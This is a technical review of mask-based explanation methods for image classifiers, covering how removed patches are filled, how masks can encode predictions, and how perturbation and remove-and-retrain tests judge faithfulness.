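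| | Brain scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 |
| Mean colour | 0.151 | 0.097 |
| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Fine-tuning on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 |
| Correction of the outputs (MCal) | 0.0074 | 0.0088 |

Attention masking was slightly worse than black patches on the brain scans and slightly better on the chest X-rays. Filling patches with the mean colour helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. If two classes start evenly split, a bias of 0.118 corresponds to a shift to about 74 and 26 percent, and MCal's bias of 0.0074 corresponds to a shift to about 56 and 44 percent.

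MCal leaves the network frozen and corrects its raw class scores. If v is the list of scores, the corrected scores are Wv + c, where W is a square matrix and c is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and c so that the corrected scores for a masked image give the class that the network predicted for the complete image. For the four classes of brain scans, the correction has only 20 adjustable numbers. In the draft's example, the correction lowers a scan's probability of "healthy" from 70% to 40%. Subtracting 1.25 from the raw score for "healthy" would be enough to do this.

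Since the bias grows as more patches disappear, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each removal rate. This partly explains how such a small method could beat fine-tuning on the chest X-rays. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning. A full matrix would be impractical for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes would require about a million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a simpler version when there are many classes.

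The evidence has two weaknesses. First, a drift towards "healthy" can be reasonable, because a random mask may cover the tumour, and a model should predict "healthy" when no tumour is visible. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the drift persists when they avoid masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely. Second, fitting the constants c makes the average corrected probabilities match the class frequencies on complete images, at least on the training data. The measure counts top classes instead of averaging probabilities, but the fitting still accounts for part of a good score.

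The explanations for the brain scans provide more direct support. The patches that LIME and a Shapley-based method ranked highest preserved the corrected model's confidence better than they preserved the uncorrected model's. The correction did not reduce accuracy at any removal rate.

### Whether a repaired model is still the same model

A surrogate has different weights from the classifier being explained. Jain and colleagues object that a result from a retrained model might not hold for the original. Hase and colleagues have the same doubt about separate models trained only to evaluate explanations.

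A surrogate learns from the original classifier's predictions rather than from the correct labels. In the ideal case, it outputs f̄, the average of the original's predictions over the possible contents of the removed patches. This average depends on both the original classifier and the data, and their effects can be hard to separate.

A classifier might rely only on a source tag that appears in the corner of a fifth of horse photographs and in no other photographs. It might give "horse" a probability of 0.95 with the tag and 0.05 without it. If the corner is hidden, an ideal surrogate gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23 when a horse is visible, because the corner may contain a tag, and 0.05 when no horse is visible. An explanation based on the surrogate would credit the horse, which the original classifier ignores. Realistic generated fills have the same problem, because they sometimes include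 the tag.

MCal cannot make this mistake because it receives only the original model's scores. If the horse doesn't affect those scores, it doesn't affect the corrected ones either. For the same reason, MCal can't recover evidence in the visible patches that the frozen network fails to detect when the other patches are removed.

Keeping the original model and accepting strange inputs also has a drawback. Hase and colleagues concede that, for a single trained model, the confidence clearly fell because part of the input was replaced. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model's response to inputs it never trained on depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with the mask token means comparing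 each prediction with the model's response to a token that never appeared in the sentiment data.

They recommend training the classifier on masked inputs before it is deployed, so that the model people use is also the model they explain. In their experiments, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. This approach suits a developer who is still training a classifier, but an auditor who receives a finished one has to choose between explaining a copy retrained on masked inputs and testing the original on masked inputs it wasn't trained to handle.

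Training on masked inputs often made the explanations score worse. On a dataset of sentence pairs, a random search for the best words to keep had a sufficiency score of −1.5 points with ordinary models and 15.4 with models trained on masked inputs, where lower is better. The negative score means that the ordinary models were more confident on a few selected words than on the full text. Hase and colleagues argue that strange inputs make it easier to find subsets that push the confidence towards 0 or 1. A small mask may therefore score very well partly because the classifier behaves oddly on incomplete inputs, and optimising for the score favours such masks.

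### What the learned vector does

Vision DiffMask leaves the classifier's weights alone and adjusts only b. The part of its loss that depends on b is the KL divergence between the original and the masked prediction, the same quantity that trains a surrogate:

surrogate: change the weights of g to lower D_KL[f(x) ‖ g(visible patches)]

Vision DiffMask: change b to lower D_KL[f(x) ‖ f(visible patches, with b elsewhere)]

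Training should therefore find a vector b that disturbs the classifier less than an arbitrary colour would, without replacing the model under study. But b has far fewer parameters than the classifier, so adjusting it can't make the classifier handle every kind of gap. It is also trained only on the masks that the gates produce.

A learned replacement vector b that preserves predictions need not be neutral. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" a probability of 0.90 on a full photograph and 0.60 when grey replaces the grass, because it uses the grass as evidence. In a dataset with many outdoor animals, training would favour a vector that acts like ordinary grass over grey, because it would preserve more predictions. With this b, the probability might be 0.89, so the gates would remove the grass. The mask would correctly show that generic grass can replace this particular grass, but it would be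 wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores the background.

Sharing b across the dataset stops it from storing the answer for each image, but it can still encode what many images have in common. It could act as a typical background, favour a frequent class or make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts from the visible patches. The gates and b also adapt to each other during training, with the gates learning to remove the patches that b replaces well. A different b could therefore lead to a different mask for the same classifier and image.

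A quick check is to put b in all 196 positions and look at the class probabilities. With nothing visible, the best possible prediction is the classifier's average prediction over the dataset, which is about 0.1 for each of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes. A strong preference for one class, such as "horse", would show that b itself acts as evidence for that class. A flat result would be less conclusive, because b may affect the prediction only when some patches are visible.

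A more demanding check keeps the finished mask and changes the stand-in, for example by dropping the tokens or using the mean colour. If the prediction holds each time, the kept patches are sufficient without relying on b. If the prediction changes, either it partly depended on b or the new stand-in disturbs the classifier, and trying several alternatives can help tell these apart. Trędowicz and colleagues fitted the "spaniel" mask with a blurred surround, and it failed this check when they made the surround grey.

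The method of removing image content can change whether a classifier appears to rely on the object or its surroundings. Kang and colleagues compared dropping tokens with adding noise on 4,375 photographs. The two methods agreed on which one the classifier relied on for 59.5% to 79.5% of the images, depending on the model and the scoring formula. Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods marked out the object differently, but it is large enough that researchers who present a mask should always report what replaced the missing patches.

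## When the mask itself carries the prediction

Even if the stand-in for removed patches were perfectly neutral, the choice of which patches to remove would still carry information. The network that makes this choice receives the whole image, so it can infer the class and signal it through the positions of the patches it keeps, whatever those patches contain. Researchers call this encoding.

### One patch that names the class

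Suppose a selector network chooses which patches of a CIFAR-10 image to keep, and a second network, the predictor, classifies the masked image. The two train together, with a penalty for every patch kept. Training could produce a simple code in which the selector keeps the first patch of the top row for an airplane, the second for an automobile, and so on up to the tenth for a truck. For a horse, the eighth class, the selector keeps only the eighth patch, which probably shows sky. The predictor outputs "horse" because of the patch's position, and would do so whatever the patch showed. The explanation looks excellent because one patch out of 196 preserves the prediction, but it suggests that the model recognises horses by a piece of sky.

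*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports this behaviour in L2X (learning to explain), which trains a selector and a predictor together and keeps a fixed number of features. When L2X kept only one pixel of each 28 by 28 image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its predictor named the correct digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the pixel's position must have encoded the answer.

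They also proved that such a code can be optimal. The lemma assumes that the image fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with every feature kept. Under these conditions, a selector and predictor trained together will keep at most one feature per image at the optimum. The proof is a counting argument. Ten classes need only ten different masks, and a 784-pixel image provides 784 single-pixel masks. Keeping a second pixel would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

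A standard vision transformer has 196 patches, so the choice of a single patch can't encode all 1,000 ImageNet classes. But there are 19,110 ways to keep two patches, which is more than enough. A further lemma covers uncertain predictions, where each mask stands for a list of class probabilities instead of one class. More than 1.2 million masks keep up to three patches, enough to distinguish "60% horse, 40% deer" from "70% horse, 30% deer".

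### Leaving out the feature that decides

Joint training also tends to omit features that only determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues call these control-flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of dying. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep only the scan or only the X-ray, depending on the troponin value. The predictor can then apply the right rule based on which test was kept. Keeping troponin as well would only add to the penalty, so the explanation omits it even though it mattered for every patient.

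Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets with 11 inputs. The sign of the eleventh input determined which of the others produced the label, so a correct explanation always includes it. Three jointly trained methods included it in 24% to 62% of cases. In theory the methods never needed to include it, and the researchers attribute the cases where they did to incomplete training or to a limit on the number of features that left room for unneeded ones.

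### Training the predictor on random masks

A code works only if the predictor learns to read it. Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half. These masks have no connection to the class, so the predictor can learn only from the visible content. They use this predictor in two ways. EVAL-X tests explanations from any method, by measuring how well the predictor does on the features they keep. REAL-X trains a new selector against it. With q for the predictor, y for the label, r for a random mask and s for the selector's mask, REAL-X has two goals:

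predictor: maximise the average of ln q(y | x masked by r)

selector: maximise the average of ln q(y | x masked by s) − λ · (number of features kept)

The table gives the results on MNIST. INVASE is another joint method, and BASE-X is a joint version of REAL-X built for comparison.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
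| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predictions from L2X's single pixels are little better than guesses. BASE-X is the most informative comparison because it uses the same optimiser and penalty as REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's own masks. For some 1s and 7s, BASE-X kept only a few pixels or none. On chest X-rays of enlarged and normal hearts, the three joint methods scored between 51.7% and 54.0% under EVAL-X, close to guessing between two equally common classes.

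EVAL-X has a weakness with masks that keep very few pixels. Random masks that keep half of 784 pixels on average nearly always keep between 350 and 434, so the predictor almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. A low score for such an image may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar input. The surrogate models of Covert and colleagues avoid this by training on every number of visible patches equally often.

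### An exact definition

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding without reference to any particular method. Let v be the set of features that an explanation keeps, a their values, and E_v = 1 the event that the explanation chose this set. The explanation encodes if, for some sets and values that actually occur,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

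In words, the fact that the explanation chose these features says something about the label that their values don't.

One of their examples uses three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a nine times out of ten, and if c is 0, it equals b nine times out of ten. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. If it shows a = 1, that value alone gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). But the choice of a over b also reveals that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

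The example also shows a limit of EVAL-X, which scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the label, where higher is better. The encoding explanation scores −0.44, while one that always shows c scores −0.69. Showing all three coins scores −0.33. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when explanations can keep only a few features, they may be unable to reach that score, and one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

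This happened to REAL-X. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, two of them coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour determined which of the two animal patches set the label. When REAL-X could keep only one patch, it kept the animal patch that set the label in every image and left out the colour. A reader would have no sign that the colour mattered, even though REAL-X's predictor had not learned a code. EVAL-X scores this kind of explanation at −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same animal patch. Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for the information in the selection. STRIPE-X scores the explanation that hides the colour at −0.87, worse than the −0.61 for the fixed patch.

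EVAL-X can also fail to detect a selector that exploits the evaluator's quirks. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a scheme that queries the evaluator until it finds a single word in a film review that produces the desired label. The word is in the review and the evaluator responds to it, but the word may have played no part in the original prediction.

### How much of this reaches DiffMask

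L2X trains a new predictor alongside its selector, whereas DiffMask freezes the original classifier and trains the mask to preserve its output. Senetaire and colleagues call this "self post-hoc". The frozen classifier cannot learn that a patch in a certain position means "horse", as L2X's predictor could. Nalmpantis and colleagues do not report testing whether Vision DiffMask's masks encode the class, so the following is inferred from its design. A mask could still carry the class in three ways.

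The first is the replacement vector b, which is trained together with the gates. All images share b, so b alone cannot indicate an image's class, but the number of copies varies between images. Suppose, for simplicity, that every copy of b adds 0.02 to the raw score for "horse" and nothing to the other classes. A mask that removes 180 patches then adds 3.6, and one that removes 100 adds 2.0. By removing 80 more patches from horse pictures, the gates could multiply the odds of "horse" by about five. In the L2X code, every patch used as a signal has a drawback, but here the signal consists of removals, which lower the size penalty.

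The second is the late gates, which have access to the class. A gate handles one patch at a time, but that is enough for a position code, because each patch needs only the rule "keep this patch if its token indicates class 8 and position 8". A gate can apply that rule if the tokens after the last layers contain both facts. The frozen classifier would still have to respond correctly to the resulting pattern, which makes this exact code unlikely.

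The third is the shape of the mask. A classifier may react to a horse-shaped region surrounded by copies of b, much as convolutional networks predicted crossword puzzles when shown black squares. Masks contain this kind of information even when nobody trains them to. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) examined masks from eight attribution methods, replacing the removed pixels with the average colour. The masks alone contained almost as much class information as the evaluation measured in the masked images.

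Vision DiffMask's test task shows how a mask can supply part of an answer. Nalmpantis and colleagues trained a vision transformer to count the red patches in a grid of nine. They accept two masks as correct, one that keeps all the red patches and one that keeps all the others. Suppose four patches are red and the mask keeps those four. The visible patches alone don't establish that the answer is four, because any of the five hidden patches could also be red. The prediction stays at four only if the transformer treats b, the vector that replaces each hidden patch, as "not red". With the opposite mask, no red patch is visible, and the prediction stays at four only if the transformer treats b as "red". Both masks encode by the definition of Puli and colleagues. This is fairly harmless here, since the gates still have to identify the red patches, but it shows that a frozen classifier doesn't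 rule out encoding.

Matching the full list of class probabilities protects against a related problem. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that explanations of a single class can make it look more likely than it is by hiding the evidence against it. For example, if a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, an explanation that omits "denies" from "denies chest pain" may make the chance appear to be 80%. The paper recommends methods that keep the whole distribution close to the original, as DiffMask does with its KL limit. A mask that raised the probability from 55% to 80% would have a KL divergence of 0.16, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.1. But the limit applies only to the output, so a mask that encodes the prediction could also meet it.

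### Moving a mask to another image

A simple experiment can separate the content of the patches from the pattern of the mask. Take the mask z_A from a photograph of a horse and apply it to a photograph of a truck, x_B:

x̂ = z_A · x_B + (1 − z_A) · b

The classifier now receives parts of the truck in the positions where the mask kept the horse. If it still predicts "horse", the mask's pattern is at least partly responsible.

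| Visible content | Mask made for | If only the content matters | If only the mask matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | "Horse" | "Horse" |
| Truck | Horse | Not "horse" | "Horse" |
| Horse | Truck | "Horse", if enough is visible | "Truck" |

One pair proves little, because a badly masked truck could resemble a horse by chance. A proper test needs many pairs and a comparison with masks from other classes that keep about as many patches. If the model labeled 30% of trucks "horse" under horse masks but only 3% under frog masks, for example, the mask's pattern would clearly affect the prediction.

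The second photograph still contributes its own content. To remove that content, one can fill the kept positions with something uninformative, such as the average patch embedding, and put b everywhere else. Filling every position with b would hide the mask and give the same result for every image. That all-b input, used earlier to check b, is still useful as a control.

If the first image's class does not return, position codes become much less likely. The swap cannot detect patches that exploit a quirk of the classifier, like the single words in the film reviews, because it does not carry over their content from the first image. It therefore also helps to test the kept patches on a surrogate trained with random masks, which may not share the original classifier's quirks.

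Changing the stand-in can also make codes harder to read. A repeated vector marks every removed position, and although dropping the tokens removes b, the position vectors of the remaining tokens still reveal which patches are missing. Realistic fills hide the pattern better. Senetaire and colleagues tested this with images of a handwritten digit next to an item of clothing, where only the digit determined the label. Selecting pixels from the clothing was therefore an error and a sign that the predictor was using the mask. When the selectors kept about 10% of the pixels, those trained with varied, sampled fills made fewer such errors than those trained with a constant fill, including the REAL-X version.

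### Confidence in meaningless fragments

A strange mask may show what the classifier depends on, even if it looks meaningless to people, rather than encode the prediction. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for when a model finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing recognisable. For one ImageNet classifier, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence, and those pixels were often near the border. For "pizza" they lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and for "traffic light" they included sky.

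On CIFAR-10, four people who saw only the selected 5% of pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time. The table shows how ResNet18, a convolutional network, performed.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

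The fourth row is the retraining test described earlier, in which the positions of the pixels could also reveal the class. The last row shows that even random pixels contain much information. The gap between 51.3% and 95.0% could come from more informative pixels, from positions that encode the class, or from both. An evaluator trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, could help separate these two effects.

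The second row matters more for DiffMask, because that network was frozen and had never trained on masked images. It still made nearly all its usual predictions from the selected pixels, but the same pixels failed with a second copy of the network. The selection therefore relied heavily on how one particular network responds, which is evidence that a selector can get the prediction it needs from a frozen classifier using fragments that are of little use to another. Vision DiffMask is much more constrained, since it selects whole patches and applies the same gates to every image.

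Testing a strange cue in complete photographs helps show whether a classifier really uses it. If a mask for "traffic light" keeps only sky, researchers can replace that sky with sky from a different street scene and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. A clear fall in confidence would suggest that the classifier uses the original sky even when the traffic light is visible. If confidence doesn't fall, the result is less informative, because the traffic light may be enough by itself. Researchers can also paste the cue into unrelated pictures, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag.

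Carter and colleagues have some evidence that reliance on small fragments affects ordinary predictions and contributes to real errors. Misclassified images needed fewer pixels to reach a given confidence than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images overall. Randomly removing 20% of the pixels during training and testing made the sufficient sets larger and raised one network's accuracy on corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%. Carter and colleagues suggest that the missing pixels disrupt bad cues, but such training also gets a network used to missing pixels, so the larger sets could equally mean that masking produces fewer artefacts.

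## How masks are tested for faithfulness

Running the classifier again on the masked image is only a first check, because a mask can preserve the prediction and still misrepresent what the classifier used. The clearest test uses a task so simple that researchers know in advance which patches a good mask should keep.

### Counting red patches

Nalmpantis and colleagues built such a task with the nine-patch grid described earlier, in which a vision transformer counts the red patches. The other patches have random colours from a set of six. The transformer made no mistakes on new grids.

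The mask that keeps only the red patches and the mask that keeps only the others can both pass these tests, but under different responses to b. With three red patches, keeping them preserves the count if the six copies of b that replace the other patches add nothing. Keeping the other six preserves it if the three copies of b that replace the red patches count as red. Because the two masks are opposites, neither can be interpreted without knowing how the transformer responds to b.

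They also argue that no smaller set of patches would be enough, but this claim depends on b too. If the transformer counted each copy of b as half a red patch, a mask could keep three patches that aren't red and remove the other six, since six halves make three. If four patches were red, the mask could keep just one patch that isn't red and remove the other eight. A real transformer may not count copies of b so exactly, but the reward for small masks would favour such a vector if training found one.

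The accepted masks also leave out patches that the transformer needs on the full grid. Turning any one of the other six patches red would change the correct answer to four, so a transformer that always counts correctly must use all nine.

Nalmpantis and colleagues report that only Vision DiffMask gave a faithful mask for every grid. Grad-CAM, attention rollout and a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, which combines attention with relevance scores traced backwards through the network, sometimes failed. The evidence is a set of pictures with no overall score, although it would have been easy to count how often each method produced one of the two accepted masks. The task is also easy for the gates. The first gate receives only a patch's own pixels, but these are enough to distinguish red from other colours, so success doesn't show that the gates make good use of the transformer's deeper layers.

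### Preserved predictions and repeatable masks

On real tasks, De Cao and colleagues checked that DiffMask's masks did not harm the model's performance. On a sentiment dataset, BERT had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 37.9% on complete sentences. It scored 38.3% with 46.3% of the input tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked instead.

This result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because training rewards the gates for preserving the model's output. It does show that the gates work on sentences they were not trained on. But exact search preserved every answer on the digit task and still gave the wrong explanation, and a mask that encodes the class would also preserve the output.

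F1 is also the wrong measure here because it compares BERT's predictions with the correct labels, not with its predictions before masking. If masking turned ten correct predictions into errors and ten errors into correct predictions, F1 could stay the same even though 20 predictions had changed. For question answering, De Cao and colleagues do report how often BERT kept its original prediction, which was over 90% of the time even when the gates for the higher layers masked more than 95% of the tokens.

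Random variation between training runs has little effect on the attributions. Over the five runs mentioned earlier, their standard deviation was 0.03 for hidden states and 0.05 for input tokens.

Yet a map can also be stable because it hardly depends on the image. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much maps change when the image changes slightly. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the most stable method, scoring 0.09 against 1.94 for Grad-CAM (lower is more stable). But its maps were nearly flat, and their brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box in 64% of images, barely more often than a random pixel would.

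### Removing patches in order of importance

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows the right mask. Most researchers therefore remove patches in the order of their scores and record how the classifier's output changes. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual versions of this test. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scoring patches first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the scores are good. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scoring patches first, and good scores should then keep accuracy high for as long as possible. The paper plots accuracy against the share of the image removed and summarizes each test as the area under that curve between 10% and 90%.

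Nalmpantis and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy and the KL divergence from the original prediction. The main text of their paper swaps the two removal orders, but the appendix has them right. The table gives the areas, which are comparable only within a row.

| | Better | Vision DiffMask | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout | Chefer, Gur and Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important patches first, KL | Higher | 39.3 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 50.5 |
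| Important patches first, accuracy | Lower | 12.9 | 12.6 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| Unimportant patches first, KL | Lower | 17.4 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| Unimportant patches first, accuracy | Higher | 21.8 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 17.1 |

Vision DiffMask did best when the unimportant patches were removed first, with a KL area of 17.4 against 26.1 for attention rollout, the next best. When the important patches were removed first, it came third of the four methods, well behind Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method.

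Nalmpantis and colleagues attribute this to the hard boundaries of their masks. Suppose a mask gives 60 patches a value near 1 and the other 136 a value near 0. It separates the two groups but hardly ranks the patches within them. Negative perturbation starts with the 136, which the gates learned to remove during training. Positive perturbation starts with the 60, in a nearly arbitrary order. If the prediction depends on just one of them, such as the patch with the horse's eye, a graded map could put it first in the removal order. With the near-binary mask, reaching it would take about 30 removals on average.

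In the Vision DiffMask paper's airplane example, Vision DiffMask keeps the whole plane, while attention rollout concentrates on the fins and so removes them first. The example is an odd choice because attention rollout did much worse than Vision DiffMask on this test overall.

Redundant evidence probably matters too. For example, a mask that kept only the source tag would do badly on positive perturbation, because the horse would still be visible after the tag was removed.

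Graded maps can also improve on one test while getting worse on the other. Bakish and colleagues extended layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network, to include the position vectors. On the smallest of three vision transformers, this improved the area for negative perturbation from 43.8 to 50.1 but worsened the area for positive perturbation, where lower is better, from 2.8 to 3.6.

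Many papers now combine the two areas. In *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), the test sets the 196 patches of a vision transformer to zero one at a time, in each order, and computes

faithfulness = area with the least important patches first − area with the most important patches first

The same subtraction on the accuracy rows of the table gives 8.9 for Vision DiffMask, 7.3 for Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2.1 for Grad-CAM and −1.0 for attention rollout. Vision DiffMask therefore has the best combined score, and the KL rows give the same order. Attention rollout's negative score means that removing the patches it ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing the ones it ranked lowest.

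The Grad-CAM column deserves some caution because a different choice of features could have made the method a stronger or weaker competitor. Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, and a vision transformer has several candidates, including patch tokens, attention weights and the outputs of feed-forward steps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to these models, and found that most don't fully specify how they adapted it. Nalmpantis and colleagues don't say which features they used either.

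### Insertion and deletion

Two other popular tests, deletion and insertion, are closely related to these. Deletion is positive perturbation, usually measured by the probability of the predicted class. Insertion starts with the whole image replaced and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a good map should make the probability rise quickly.

Insertion and negative perturbation use the same images in reverse order. With 196 patches, restoring the top 49 gives the same image as removing the bottom 147, if both tests fill the missing patches the same way. *READ* (2026), which covers video models, therefore reports only one of the two. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion, deletion, and positive and negative perturbation for ViT-B/16. Because these tests overlap so much, good results on all four are weaker evidence than they appear.

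The term "deletion score" doesn't always refer to the same test either. Trędowicz and colleagues report two deletion scores, one for removing the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, and one for removing the least relevant pixels first, where higher is better. Readers have to check the removal order before comparing numbers between papers.

Some faithfulness tests fail to distinguish between explanation methods. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of pixels and checks whether groups with higher total attribution scores cause larger drops in the output. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to 13 methods on eight networks, most of them vision transformers. The average correlations all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while those for single images typically varied by more than 0.2. A statistical test on the 11 methods that work on every network found no detectable difference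 between them (p = 0.57). One likely reason is that each group contained only 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, so replacing it barely changed the output.

### When the test and the method share a fill

All these tests must replace the removed patches with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a linear model, which multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. For example, one feature might have a weight of 1 and a value of 5, and another a weight of 3 and a value of 1.

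| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 1 | 3 |
| Value x | 5 | 1 |
| Change in output when the value is set to 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Average change when noise between 0 and 1 is added | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Setting a feature to zero changes the output by w_i · x_i, so feature 1 matters more. Occlusion with zeros and multiplying the gradient by the input both give this ranking. Adding noise to a feature changes the output in proportion to w_i alone, so feature 2 matters more, and the plain gradient ranks the features this way. Each ranking is correct for its own definition of removal. A deletion test that fills with zeros will therefore score the first ranking higher, and one that adds noise will score the second higher, even though we fully understand the model.

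The same thing happens with real networks. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 using 11 fills, and the methods' ranking under deletion changed strongly with the fill. They found similar instability on a vision transformer.

Rankings under insertion were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the network's normal range, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's own features. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, so it favours methods that quickly bring the image back into that range. For most fills, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image was all fill.

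A method that removes patches in the same way as the test has a built-in advantage. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives the example of a method for language models that scores each feature by setting it to zero and measuring the effect on the prediction. In theory, this method should rank first in insertion and deletion tests that track the same change in probability, because those tests repeat the measurement behind its scores.

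The advantage would be larger for Vision DiffMask, because training adjusts b and the gates together. Suppose b acts like ordinary grass, as in the earlier example. In a negative perturbation test that fills removed patches with b, the prediction will then hold without the real grass, so the test mostly measures the training objective again. Filling the patches with black squares instead could disturb the classifier and give the same mask a worse score. Nalmpantis and colleagues don't state what replaced the removed patches in their curves, so it is hard to judge how much the fill helped or hurt their method.

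Picard and colleagues propose a fill that depends on the network but not on the image. They generate a picture that brings the activations just before the final layer as close to zero as possible, so it gives the network little evidence for any class. The vector b also depends on the network and stays the same for every image, but it is trained to preserve predictions, whereas a fill for testing should remove information.

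A result is stronger if it survives a change of fill. Trędowicz and colleagues fitted their SEAMS masks with blurred and distorted copies of the photograph, then tested them with other fills. In one test, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and estimated the others from their neighbours, with some noise. With SEAMS masks, ViT-B/16 gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the next best method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. SEAMS also came first when they replaced the least relevant pixels with the average colour. This is the more independent test, because filling from neighbours is fairly similar to blurring. Dropping tokens is another useful check for transformers, and *READ* reports results with both an average fill and dropped tokens.

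### Removing and retraining

Replacing pixels can disturb the classifier even when the fill favours no explanation method. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because such images were unfamiliar. This unfamiliarity helps explain why random explanations did as well as real ones in the top-k test on ResNet-50.

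Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

They repeat this for shares between 10% and 90%. A map is better if accuracy falls faster. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings on this test. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better.

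ROAR takes a lot of computation. The study required 1,350 training runs, five for each combination of 18 methods, three datasets and five removal levels. ROAR also needs a map for every training image. Vision DiffMask could supply these, but MaRC takes a minute per image and would need more than two years on one machine to process ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs.

The more serious difficulty is that ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one under study. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by their source tag, and an accurate map marks the tag. ROAR removes the tag from every photograph, and the new network learns to recognise the animal instead. Its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor score. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) identifies the key assumption that the retrained model learns the same features as the original.

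Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to argue that testing without retraining is misleading, but the example can also be read as support for that test. Their data have 16 features that share a source of noise, and only four of them contain the signal. When they removed the twelve features without signal first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the other four began to be removed. But a model can use a feature that contains only noise to subtract that noise from the others. The original model may therefore have depended on the twelve, in which case a faithful explanation of it would include them. ROAR measures how much information the features add to the data, not which features one trained model uses.

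*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that the retrained network can also learn a link between the removed region and the label. If Vision DiffMask outlines horses well, removing the patches it keeps leaves horse-shaped holes. The new network can recognise these holes, so its accuracy stays high and a good mask scores badly. In a test that keeps the marked patches and removes the rest, the same effect would make the mask look better than it is. EVAL-X avoids this by training its evaluator on random masks.

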